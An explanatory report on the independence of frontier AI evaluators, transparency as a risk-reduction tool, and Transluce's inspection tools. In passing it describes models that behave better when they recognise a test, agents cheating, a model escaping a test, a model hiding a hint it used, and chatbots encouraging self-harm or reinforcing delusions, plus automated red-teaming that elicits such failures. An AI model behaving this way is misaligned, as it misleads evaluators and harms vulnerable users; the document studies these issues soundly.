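Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each large AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

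These measures would reduce assessors' incentive to please a client. If the fund chooses the assessors, they no longer risk losing next year's contract with a company by writing a harsh report, and rotation means there would be little such repeat work to lose. The difficulty is setting up the fund, because Koivula and Tlaie want the first money to come from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's choice of assessors can stop paying.

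A government could fund assessors through a compulsory levy on frontier developers, so that developers could not withhold money after a bad assessment. American law already requires listed companies to finance the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors, and companies must pay even if an inspection goes badly. A similar levy on developers would need legislation, and whoever distributed the money would have considerable power over the assessors.

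A third possibility is for the developer to pay for its own assessment while a regulator or another neutral body selects the assessor and fixes the fee. This needs no central fund. However, random selection works less well in AI than in Gujarat, because only a few organisations can assess a frontier model. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which has designed a system of government-licensed assessors, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". He has an interest in this, since Fathom promotes its own system, but the result in Gujarat supports him. The regulator there could make plants accept an auditor they had not chosen, but nobody yet has that power over AI companies in general.

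### Dependence on donors

An institute that refuses company money has to rely on donors, and very few donors give tens of millions of dollars. The donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts total about $50 million since 2022, not counting gifts below $70,000. About $47.8 million of this, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. One grant in October 2026 was worth $22.7 million. Epoch gets most of its funding from grants and donations, so Coefficient Giving has more power over its survival than any AI company does.

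Coefficient Giving's main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who have also invested in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the writer Kevin Bass's accusation that the couple's Anthropic shares help fund METR, which then reviews Anthropic too favourably. Protos did not verify this. Forbes reported that the couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated it at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

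Moskovitz replied that all the shares are in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and bring the couple no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures in its published list of main supporters, which is incomplete.

These replies address personal enrichment, but a foundation that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well, and the groups it supports can expect larger grants. Donors other than Moskovitz have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, took part. Tallinn is the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund and Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, have each supported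 both METR and Epoch.

Even so, this conflict is much weaker than Accenture's. A donor's shares would bias a METR report only if METR expected the report to lower Anthropic's value noticeably and expected the donor to punish it for that. Many of these donors give because they fear an AI catastrophe, so they may prefer alarming findings, which would create a bias against Anthropic. METR also has several kinds of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, so losing one would hurt it less than losing Coefficient Giving would hurt Epoch.

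Donors probably influence which subjects get studied more than what the studies conclude, because they decide what to fund before the research begins. Several of METR's supporters, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have close links to effective altruism, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and it has given great weight to catastrophic risks from AI. Its donors have no financial reason to neglect AI surveillance at work or the power of large companies, but they may think other dangers are worse. An institute like AI Now needs different donors, and if they are less wealthy, the subjects it studies will get less attention.

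### Staff and friendships

METR, whose founder came from OpenAI, has continued to hire from the companies it assesses. Xataka reported that Joe Benton had just joined from Anthropic and that Josh Engels had come from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led the nonprofit where METR began, now sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

Evaluators have good reason to hire people who have worked for AI developers. In its earlier appeal for funds, METR said that developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how they trained them. It therefore needs researchers who could otherwise work for a developer, and has to compete with developers' pay. Someone who has trained a frontier model also knows where problems are likely to go unnoticed. But as Koivula and Tlaie point out, former employees often still own shares that they could not sell when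 they left. An evaluator may also hope for a job later at the company being evaluated.

Personal ties are harder to deal with. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but argues that it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

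The field is so small that a rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave almost nobody to assess frontier models. A narrower rule would be easier to follow. An institute could bar people from assessing a company if they own shares in it, have worked there recently or have a partner who works there, and still use their knowledge elsewhere.

AEF-1, a standard written by a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, covers conflicts of interest and other working conditions. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it. Its employment check misses recent departures from a company, past consulting work and open job offers. It is lenient about family and friends, and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To illustrate these gaps, Bak-Coleman invents a man who leaves an AI company,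 gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation body with money from their father's charity. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is a caricature, but a few more questions on the disclosure form could close several of the gaps.

### Access and the choice of subject

METR's $71 million in commitments could pay for extensive use of AI models, but money cannot buy it access to an unreleased model. NPR reports that METR has acknowledged that its work with nonpublic models and the free computing it receives give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Pooled funding would not remove this incentive, because an assessor whose salary is secure may still soften a report if a harsh one could mean losing access to the next model.

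Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law would best protect assessors' access if it also prevented companies from replacing them after an unfavorable report.

The company's control over access also gives it influence over what assessors study. When OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November 2026, it said that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they may talk to. Mother Jones disclosed a conflict of interest,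 as its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Some limits are reasonable, since a company has to protect its secrets and its employees' time. But an assessor who cannot interview the engineer responsible for a failure may study a different question that is less awkward for the company. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the companies also sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

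### What a company can do to its critics

Researchers who test a public model without permission risk losing their accounts. In March 2024, more than 200 AI researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue people who test models responsibly. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* explains that the companies wrote their rules to prevent misuse but applied them so broadly that honest testers were afraid to look for faults. Losing an account could stop an institute's testing project halfway.

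A company can also put pressure on its own employees, who are often an assessor's best source. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account. Even if OpenAI was right in these cases, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

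In 2025, during its court battle with Elon Musk over its plan to change its corporate structure, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The recipients included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and two small campaign groups, Encode and The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home to deliver one. In it, OpenAI asked for his private messages about a California AI safety bill, including those to legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said that OpenAI wanted to know every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

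OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. A defendant may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying other groups to attack it, and Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier. But Calvin and Johnston said Musk did not fund their groups. Private messages about a state bill also had little to do with his lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, also publicly criticised the subpoenas.

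The episode shows how expensive criticism can become for a group with a handful of staff, which may have to hire lawyers even if it never hands over a document. The recipients were mainly campaigners and funders, so it is not evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for the result of a safety test. An institute that already publishes a full list of its donors and contracts can answer questions about its funding quickly, but it would still need money for lawyers if a company asked for its correspondence.

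## What transparency is, and the argument that it reduces risk

An institute with secure funding and good lawyers can publish unwelcome findings about a frontier developer. Publishing them makes a model safer only if someone understands them and has some way to make the company change course. People who call for transparency often overlook these conditions, partly because the word has several meanings.

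### Four meanings of transparency

Disclosure is information that a company itself publishes or hands over, such as a statement in a system card that a new model refuses 99% of requests for help with making a dangerous pathogen. A company can disclose a test result, a training method, an accident or the reasons for a release, either to everyone or only to a regulator. It can do so before training starts, on the day of release or, as OpenAI did with the German programming wiki, only after outsiders have found out.

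Outside testers have access when they can send the model their own requests, rather than relying on the company's choice of questions. They can learn more if they can also examine earlier versions of the model and internal records, and talk to staff. Developers usually give this deeper access to a few chosen organizations under contract. Access granted only a week before release may come too late.

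Neither the company's figure nor the tester's results would show why the model refuses. It may react only to certain words, and comply when a user rephrases the request. An explanation would identify what happens inside the model to produce the refusal. Researchers want such explanations to predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested, whereas a person denied a loan by an AI system may only want the reason for that one decision. Developers can explain only a small part of what happens inside their own models, so a company could disclose everything it knows and still be unable to explain the refusal.

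Verification means that someone other than the company confirms the 99% figure. The verifier would check that the company ran the test as described, did not leave out worse results, and tested the same model it sells. The verifier usually needs confidential records to do this, but the public may need only the verdict. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate verdict may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

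### The argument and its premises

The best-known account of how disclosure changes behaviour is *Full Disclosure*, a study of American laws that make organisations publish specific facts in order to reduce a specific risk. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) call this targeted transparency. A safety standard requires a company to act in a certain way, and a tax charges it for doing otherwise. A disclosure law requires the company to publish the facts, but neither the company nor its customers have to change what they do. The company learns whether its conduct is acceptable only from how customers, investors or neighbours react, so the outcome is hard to predict.

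When such a law works, people notice the new information, understand it and change their choices. The company then notices the change and responds in a way that reduces the risk. For frontier AI, the argument that transparency reduces risk has five premises:

1. The company discloses the facts that matter for the risk.
2. Those facts are accurate.
3. Someone who receives them can interpret them.
4. That person or body has the power to act on them.
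5. The company responds by lowering the risk, and not by gaming the measure.

The argument fails if any one of these five premises is false, so it can be weak even when each is fairly likely. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the chances are linked. For example, a regulator with the power to act can also insist on accurate facts.

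Economists have a theory of why companies might disclose facts without a law requiring it. If buyers can easily check a claim, the best company will publish its results. The second best will then publish too, so that buyers don't confuse it with worse ones, and so on until only the worst company is silent. This often does not happen. Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade posted online. An AI developer has much more to lose from an unfavourable fact than a restaurant does, and outsiders can't easily check what it publishes.

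The power to act may be the hardest thing to supply. Archon Fung, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, and Stephen Kosack reviewed 16 experiments on transparency and development and judged 11 successful. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Does transparency improve governance?*, success was more likely where consumers had alternatives or public officials were willing to act. Customers of AI companies have alternatives, which helps if a chatbot gives unreliable answers. It helps much less if a model might escape from a test or assist a terrorist, because most of the victims would be people who never bought it. A customer who switched would give up a useful product for a tiny reduction in a danger everyone shares.

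Disclosure about AI is more like disclosure about pollution than about consumer goods. Fung and colleagues describe how figures on toxic emissions helped community groups put pressure on factories. Groups that could put similar pressure on AI developers include legislators, regulators, investors and the developers' own employees. A disclosure law can give these groups facts, but they still need some authority or leverage to act on them.

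Even a company that responds may not reduce the risk. Fung and colleagues give the example of shoppers who read the new nutrition labels on cookies and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, so the labels change behaviour without improving anyone's health. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the example of hospitals that had to publish some measures of patient safety but not others. Such hospitals may neglect the unpublished risks or turn away very sick patients. An AI company could similarly train a model to do well on a published test, or change whatever raises its score in a public index. Models that can tell a test from real use might produce misleadingly good results even if nobody at the company intended it.

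A disclosure requirement can change a company's behavior before anyone reads what it discloses. Weil and colleagues note that some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution when they learned they would have to report it, before the public or the press had reacted. This is probably the most promising way for disclosure to reduce AI risk, because a developer that expects to publish an embarrassing result can fix the problem first. But it will have little reason to do so unless it expects someone to cause it trouble over the result.

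Weil and colleagues, leading theorists of disclosure, also advise governments to look for other tools when experts do not agree on how to measure a risk, when nobody can communicate it clearly, or when agencies lack the capacity to oversee disclosure. They think a ban may be better if people's varied responses to the information would leave an unacceptable danger, as with mercury in food. Experts do not yet agree on how to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Their advice therefore implies that disclosure is a poor choice as the main protection against that risk, though it can support other measures.

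### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

*Full Disclosure* uses restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County as its model case of successful transparency. Over three evenings in November 1997, a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county decided to make restaurants display a window card showing the grade, from A to C, from their latest health inspection. The rule took effect in January 1998, and almost all the county's cities adopted it within a year. Inspectors had long visited restaurants, but now diners could see the results when choosing where to eat. Fung and colleagues think this is why the policy worked, since people rarely use information that takes extra effort to find.

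The economists Jin and Leslie reported three effects of the cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants' revenue, which had not previously responded to hygiene scores, became about 5% higher with an A than with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The third finding was essential to their argument because it suggested that kitchens really were cleaner. Scores could have risen without any change in the kitchens if inspectors had become more generous once a grade could hurt a restaurant's business.

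Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. In 61% of the policy debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness. Yet nobody had re-examined that result for nearly 15 years.

Ho and colleagues did so because they were planning a randomised trial of grading in Seattle and the surrounding county. They noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much from year to year that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. The original study had used data on admissions from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected data on admissions from 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella going back to 1964.

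The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades came in. The main source appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single ranch. Illness was therefore already falling in 1998, both in Los Angeles and in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading policy. Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 25.2 in 1994 to 11.8 in 1999 in Los Angeles, and from 24.8 to 11.0 in Orange County, which had no grades. In 1998 alone, cases fell by 41% in Orange County and by about 20% in Los Angeles. Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made its recovery look like an effect of the grades.

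The original statistical model had another fault. Jin and Leslie wanted to subtract two things from the fall in Los Angeles: the change in foodborne illness elsewhere, and any local change in other digestive disorders, which the grades should not affect. But their model assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when in fact one was falling and the other rising. Ho and colleagues let each follow its own trend and used the rest of Southern California for comparison. Their results, in changes to the natural logarithm of hospital admissions after grading began, were as follows (a change of −0.19 is a fall of about 17%):

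| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive disorders | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect of the grades is the difference for foodborne illness minus the difference for other disorders, which is 0.02 before rounding, or close to zero. The original model gives −0.28 for the same comparison, a fall of about 24%. Ho and colleagues also applied the original model to the other counties of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found a similar apparent benefit there.

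Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They pointed out that illness had fallen much more in Los Angeles than in central and northern California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that inspectors needed months to grade over 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually. Instead, the model's estimated effect is equally large across the region within the first three months, which the outbreak explains much better.

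Ho and colleagues did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably responded to the grades. But without the hospital result, lenient inspectors could again explain the higher scores. Some evidence supports this explanation. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. According to LAist, Los Angeles health officials admitted 17 years after the system began that restaurants with significant violations were still getting As.

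The grades may still have affected health. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure*, an earlier version of Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader's paper, notes that better statistical designs lack the power to detect even substantial effects. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports favourable results from a later study. But that study compared the city with the rest of the state, and a local outbreak could distort the comparison, much as one did in California.

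The restaurant grades had nearly every advantage a disclosure policy can have. County officials made the measurements, the law required restaurants to display the grades, anyone could understand them, and dissatisfied diners could easily go elsewhere. Researchers still cannot say with confidence whether fewer people became ill. It will be harder still to show that disclosure has reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe, because catastrophes are far rarer than food poisoning and there is no equivalent of a neighbouring county to use as a comparison. Leslie also warned against applying the lesson of the restaurant grades everywhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were not ideal for them.

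### Seeing a system and understanding it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and AI Now co-founder Kate Crawford object to the assumption that people who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. For example, a company can hide an important fact among thousands of unimportant ones, and exposing a problem achieves little if nobody has power over those responsible. Even a complete copy of a model would mean nothing to most people, since it consists of billions of numbers.

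Institutes can interpret such material for the public, but even experts struggle when a company leaves out information they need. OpenAI published the results of its biological risk tests for its 2024 model o1-preview. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that one independent analyst praised OpenAI for publishing them but concluded, "I can't tell if o1-preview meets OpenAI's definition of 'high risk.'" He doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

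This example supports Ananny and Crawford, but it also shows why disclosure is useful. The analyst could not determine how dangerous the model was, but he could see that OpenAI's tests did not settle the question, only because OpenAI had published them. Outsiders can often find a gap in an argument without knowing how to fill it, and that may be enough for a decision about whether to release a model.

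### Attackers, rivals and unwelcome findings

A detailed report on which steps towards a biological weapon a model can help with would also be useful to someone who wants to build one. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has proposed three levels of disclosure for biological tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). Companies would publish some information, share some only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. They would share information more widely only if they were highly confident that it would not help attackers or draw attention to a dangerous idea.

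This is a sensible way to handle the danger, but companies do the sorting, and they could classify an embarrassing result as hazardous. An outside expert who sees both the result and the reason for withholding it could guard against this. Researchers are also developing structured transparency, which lets an outsider learn one agreed fact without seeing the rest of the confidential material.

Companies also worry that disclosure will help their rivals. That is a good reason to keep a new training method secret but a poor reason to conceal an accident, because a developer can report that its model broke out of a test without revealing how the model was trained.

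A developer that must publish every dangerous ability it finds can keep its record clean by looking less hard. Los Angeles restaurants could not do this, because county inspectors chose when to visit and what to check. A duty to publish AI test results therefore works best when developers must also run certain tests or must let outsiders run them. Requiring developers to list the tests they skipped would also help. A long list would at least prompt readers to ask why, whereas readers of a system card that omits a subject may not realize that anyone should have tested it.

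### Whether disclosure can support trust

AVERI argues that transparency alone cannot give people well-founded trust in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues give three reasons: many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, interpreting those details requires expertise, and other industries have a poor record of checking their own work. They add that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They propose audits with deep access to non-public evidence.

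AVERI has good reasons for this conclusion, although one would expect it from an organization that exists to promote audits. The reasons mainly concern whether the facts are accurate and whether anyone can interpret them. Brundage and colleagues use "transparency" to mean what a company makes public. An audit adds access and verification, so people who use the word more broadly may not disagree with them.

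Audits still require trust, because the public has to rely on the auditor instead of the company. The Gujarat pollution trial showed how unreliable auditors can be when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Even a sound audit report does not force anyone to act on it. Disclosure can be useful even if it produces no trust, because a company may reduce a danger just to avoid reporting it.

### What METR asked companies to share

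On 27 June 2025 METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it described as a preliminary write-up below its usual standard for publication. METR considered current disclosure insufficient for identifying risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. It wanted developers to share more about how they train their models and what those models can do, including unreleased models.

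In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers should test for dangerous abilities before their own staff use a model widely, and should give outsiders some assurance about how they use models internally. It accepted that developers need not share everything, since transparency sometimes conflicts with security. In March, METR's *AI Action Plan comment* advised the US government to consider requiring reports on the largest training runs and deployments, and recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their own research.

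The June proposal acknowledged that disclosure could leak commercial secrets or discourage developers from looking for risks. METR therefore suggested giving different information to different recipients, whether government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, so that facts too sensitive to publish could still reach someone outside the company.

Each recipient has a different weakness. A government may be able to act on a warning but lack the staff to interpret technical evidence. Outside researchers can interpret it but have little power, particularly if they aren't allowed to publish what they learn. An intermediary can study confidential material and pass on only a conclusion, which protects secrets well but requires everyone else to trust its judgement. METR would be an obvious choice for that role, so it has some stake in this part of its own proposal. None of the three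 arrangements would do much about a developer that avoids finding risks, unless the recipient could ask for tests as well as results.

METR has since become more specific about the evidence it wants. Its 2026 proposal on informing the public about loss of control covers three subjects. The first is what a developer's internal incidents show about its models, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. The second is whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. The third is how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. Developers would work with METR to produce the evidence as well as share it.

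METR piloted a joint assessment with developers in early 2026. It called the pilot an excellent step forward in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but said future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public.

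## Tools and measurements that anyone can inspect

METR can assess a developer's internal incidents only if the developer shares the evidence. Researchers need far less cooperation to study a model once it is public. Anyone with an account can send it questions, and some developers let people download a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. Researchers with the weights can run the model privately, examine its internal activity and publish everything others need to repeat the experiment. Readers usually can't check the claims in a company's system card this way.

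### Docent: reading what agents did

An AI agent that works on a long task leaves a transcript of what it wrote, the commands it ran and their output. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), about as much text as a long novel, so a test with several hundred runs produces more than any team can read. The final score shows how often the agent succeeded, but not why it failed or whether it cheated.

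Transluce built Docent to search such records using a language model. A user loads the transcripts, asks a question in ordinary English, such as why an agent keeps failing, and gets a report. Counting a behaviour takes more work, because someone first has to define it. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, notes that even people struggle to agree on what counts as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Docent turns a loose description into a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. Experts can criticise and correct the rubric before a language model applies it to every transcript.

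Transluce used Docent to investigate why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page on which Transluce describes its work, the cause was time limits. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts and the older one in 29%, although the instructions never mentioned a limit. The newer model may only have been slower, which matters only to some users, but the scores alone would have made it look worse at the tasks themselves.

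The language model that reads the transcripts can make mistakes too. In June 2026 Transluce added a feature, described in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), that breaks an investigation into steps. It displays the instructions and results of each step, so that another researcher can find where an error occurred. The UK AI Security Institute has released a similar open-source tool, described in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Researchers can run the same transcripts through both tools and see whether the results agree.

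### Monitor: looking inside a model

Monitor is Transluce's tool for examining a model's internal activity. A language model contains many units called neurons, which become more or less active as it processes text. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with public weights. They trained a second model to write each description from passages that strongly activate the neuron. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

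Monitor uses these descriptions to group the neurons most active while the model answers a question. The user can then suppress a group and see whether the answer changes. A reader of Transluce's opening letter asked the model how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed activity in neurons associated with currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

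The change in the answer is better evidence than the descriptions alone because it shows that those neurons affected the result. But it is a single case, and suppressing neurons might correct one answer by luck. A more convincing experiment would test whether suppressing the same neurons also corrects answers to other questions about the letter r without changing unrelated answers.

Transluce has since trained models it calls Predictive Concept Decoders, which translate another model's internal state into a short list of concepts and use the list to answer questions about that model's behaviour. 3Blue1Brown reports that the decoders can reveal information a model conceals, such as a secret hint it has used. Other groups publish similar resources, including the open-source platform Neuronpedia, which covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models by November 2026.

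Outsiders can't inspect the internal workings of Claude or GPT because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the models' weights secret. But outsiders can still search these models for bad behaviour by sending them prompts, as Transluce did with GPT-4o in 2024.

### The propensity bound: finding rare behaviour

Random prompts will usually miss a rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in a million times. A tester who asks the question 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000), and would need to ask about three million times to have a 95% chance. But if the public asks such questions ten million times a day, about ten people a day will get the dangerous answer. Pernice and Aranguri also note in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that a one-in-a-million behaviour rarely appears in testing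 but almost inevitably appears after release.

Transluce looks for prompts that make the behaviour more likely. It trains an investigator agent, a language model that writes prompts and is rewarded when a prompt produces the behaviour described in a rubric. If the behaviour is very rare, almost every prompt receives no reward, so the agent has no signal that one prompt was slightly better than another. Transluce developed the propensity bound (PRBO) to give the agent a reward that rises gradually as the prompts improve.

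The calculation uses a second model, the proposal model, which produces the unwanted kind of answer much more often. For each of its answers, researchers work out how likely the target model would have been to write the same words. Let M(y) be the probability that the target model writes answer y to a given prompt, and q(y) the probability that the proposal model does. Let s(y) be a score, above 0 and up to 1, for how fully the answer shows the behaviour. The target's propensity is the average score of its own answers. A standard result in probability, Jensen's inequality, gives a lower bound of this kind:

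log(propensity) ≥ average, over answers from the proposal model, of [log M(y) − log q(y) + log s(y)]

In a simple invented example, only two answers, A and B, show the behaviour, and both score 1. The target model writes A three times in a million and B once in a million, so its true propensity is four in a million. The proposal model writes each of them half the time. Dividing the target model's probability for each answer by the proposal model's gives six in a million for A and two in a million for B. The bound is the geometric mean of these two ratios, √(6 × 2), or about 3.5 in a million. If the proposal model wrote only A, the bound would be three in a million. Both bounds are below the true propensity, and researchers can estimate them from a few answers instead of millions.

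The investigator agent can use the bound to detect progress that ordinary testing would miss. If a new wording raises the bound from one in a billion to one in ten million, the agent learns to write more prompts like it, even though neither wording would produce a failure in a few thousand attempts.

A high bound shows a problem, but a low one does not show that the model is safe, because it may only reflect a poorly chosen proposal model. The method also requires the target model's probability for a given text, which anyone can calculate from public weights but commercial services often do not supply. And a bound calculated for one prompt does not show how often real users would write similar prompts. Schwettmann suggests filling this gap with data from real users or realistic simulated ones.

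### What Transluce found

Transluce used the propensity bound to find ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. It tested models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, all of which have public weights. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) is a much larger published collection of failures, with more than 175,000 transcripts from six models and over 1,300 patterns of failure. One model answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat, and another made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. In one of the most serious cases, a model told a user whose medical bills were ruining their family that they should end their own life, then recommended a crisis line in the same answer.

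Some of these behaviours appeared in 1% of responses to a prompt, and others in almost all of them. Because the search was designed to find failures, the catalogue is a poor guide to how common they are in everyday use. It is more useful to companies whose products are built on these models and may have the same faults, and to researchers looking for the causes.

The project also showed how easily automated judging can go wrong. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search program exploited such errors because they were easier to find than real failures. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label transcripts and revised the rubric until the judge's ratings consistently matched theirs.

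Transluce's mental health study, published in August, included the commercial chatbots that most people use. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the study tested 77 model variants, and that older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82% of simulated chats. Chinese models did worse overall.

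Most models still helped too readily with farewell notes or fiction about a user's own suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, responses contained both the harmful material and a suggestion to seek support. A test that checked only whether the chatbot mentioned a helpline would have counted many of these responses as safe.

This study was less independent of the companies than *WeirdChat*. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. This probably improved the study, but outsiders cannot check how well the patterns represent the original chats. Transluce planned to publish its evaluation tools by the end of 2026, which would let others repeat the simulations.

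Transluce is a partner of the Youth AI Safety Institute, which the children's media charity Common Sense Media (2026) launched in May. The institute plans to test the AI products that children use most and publish the results, as crash-test programmes do for cars. Its funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, but it says it has complete editorial independence.

Torney, the institute's head of standards, doubts that simulations like Transluce's can settle whether a product is safe for teenagers. *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* objects that most tests connect directly to the underlying model. They leave out parental controls, memory and the product's procedures for a user in crisis, so they may score a version of the product that no teenager has used. Torney's team therefore sets up accounts for fictional users of a particular age, and its staff and child-safety experts hold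 the conversations themselves. A full assessment can take weeks, by which time the company may have changed the product. Automated tests are much better for comparing dozens of models, but the slower method is more useful for advising a parent about one app.

### METR's time horizon

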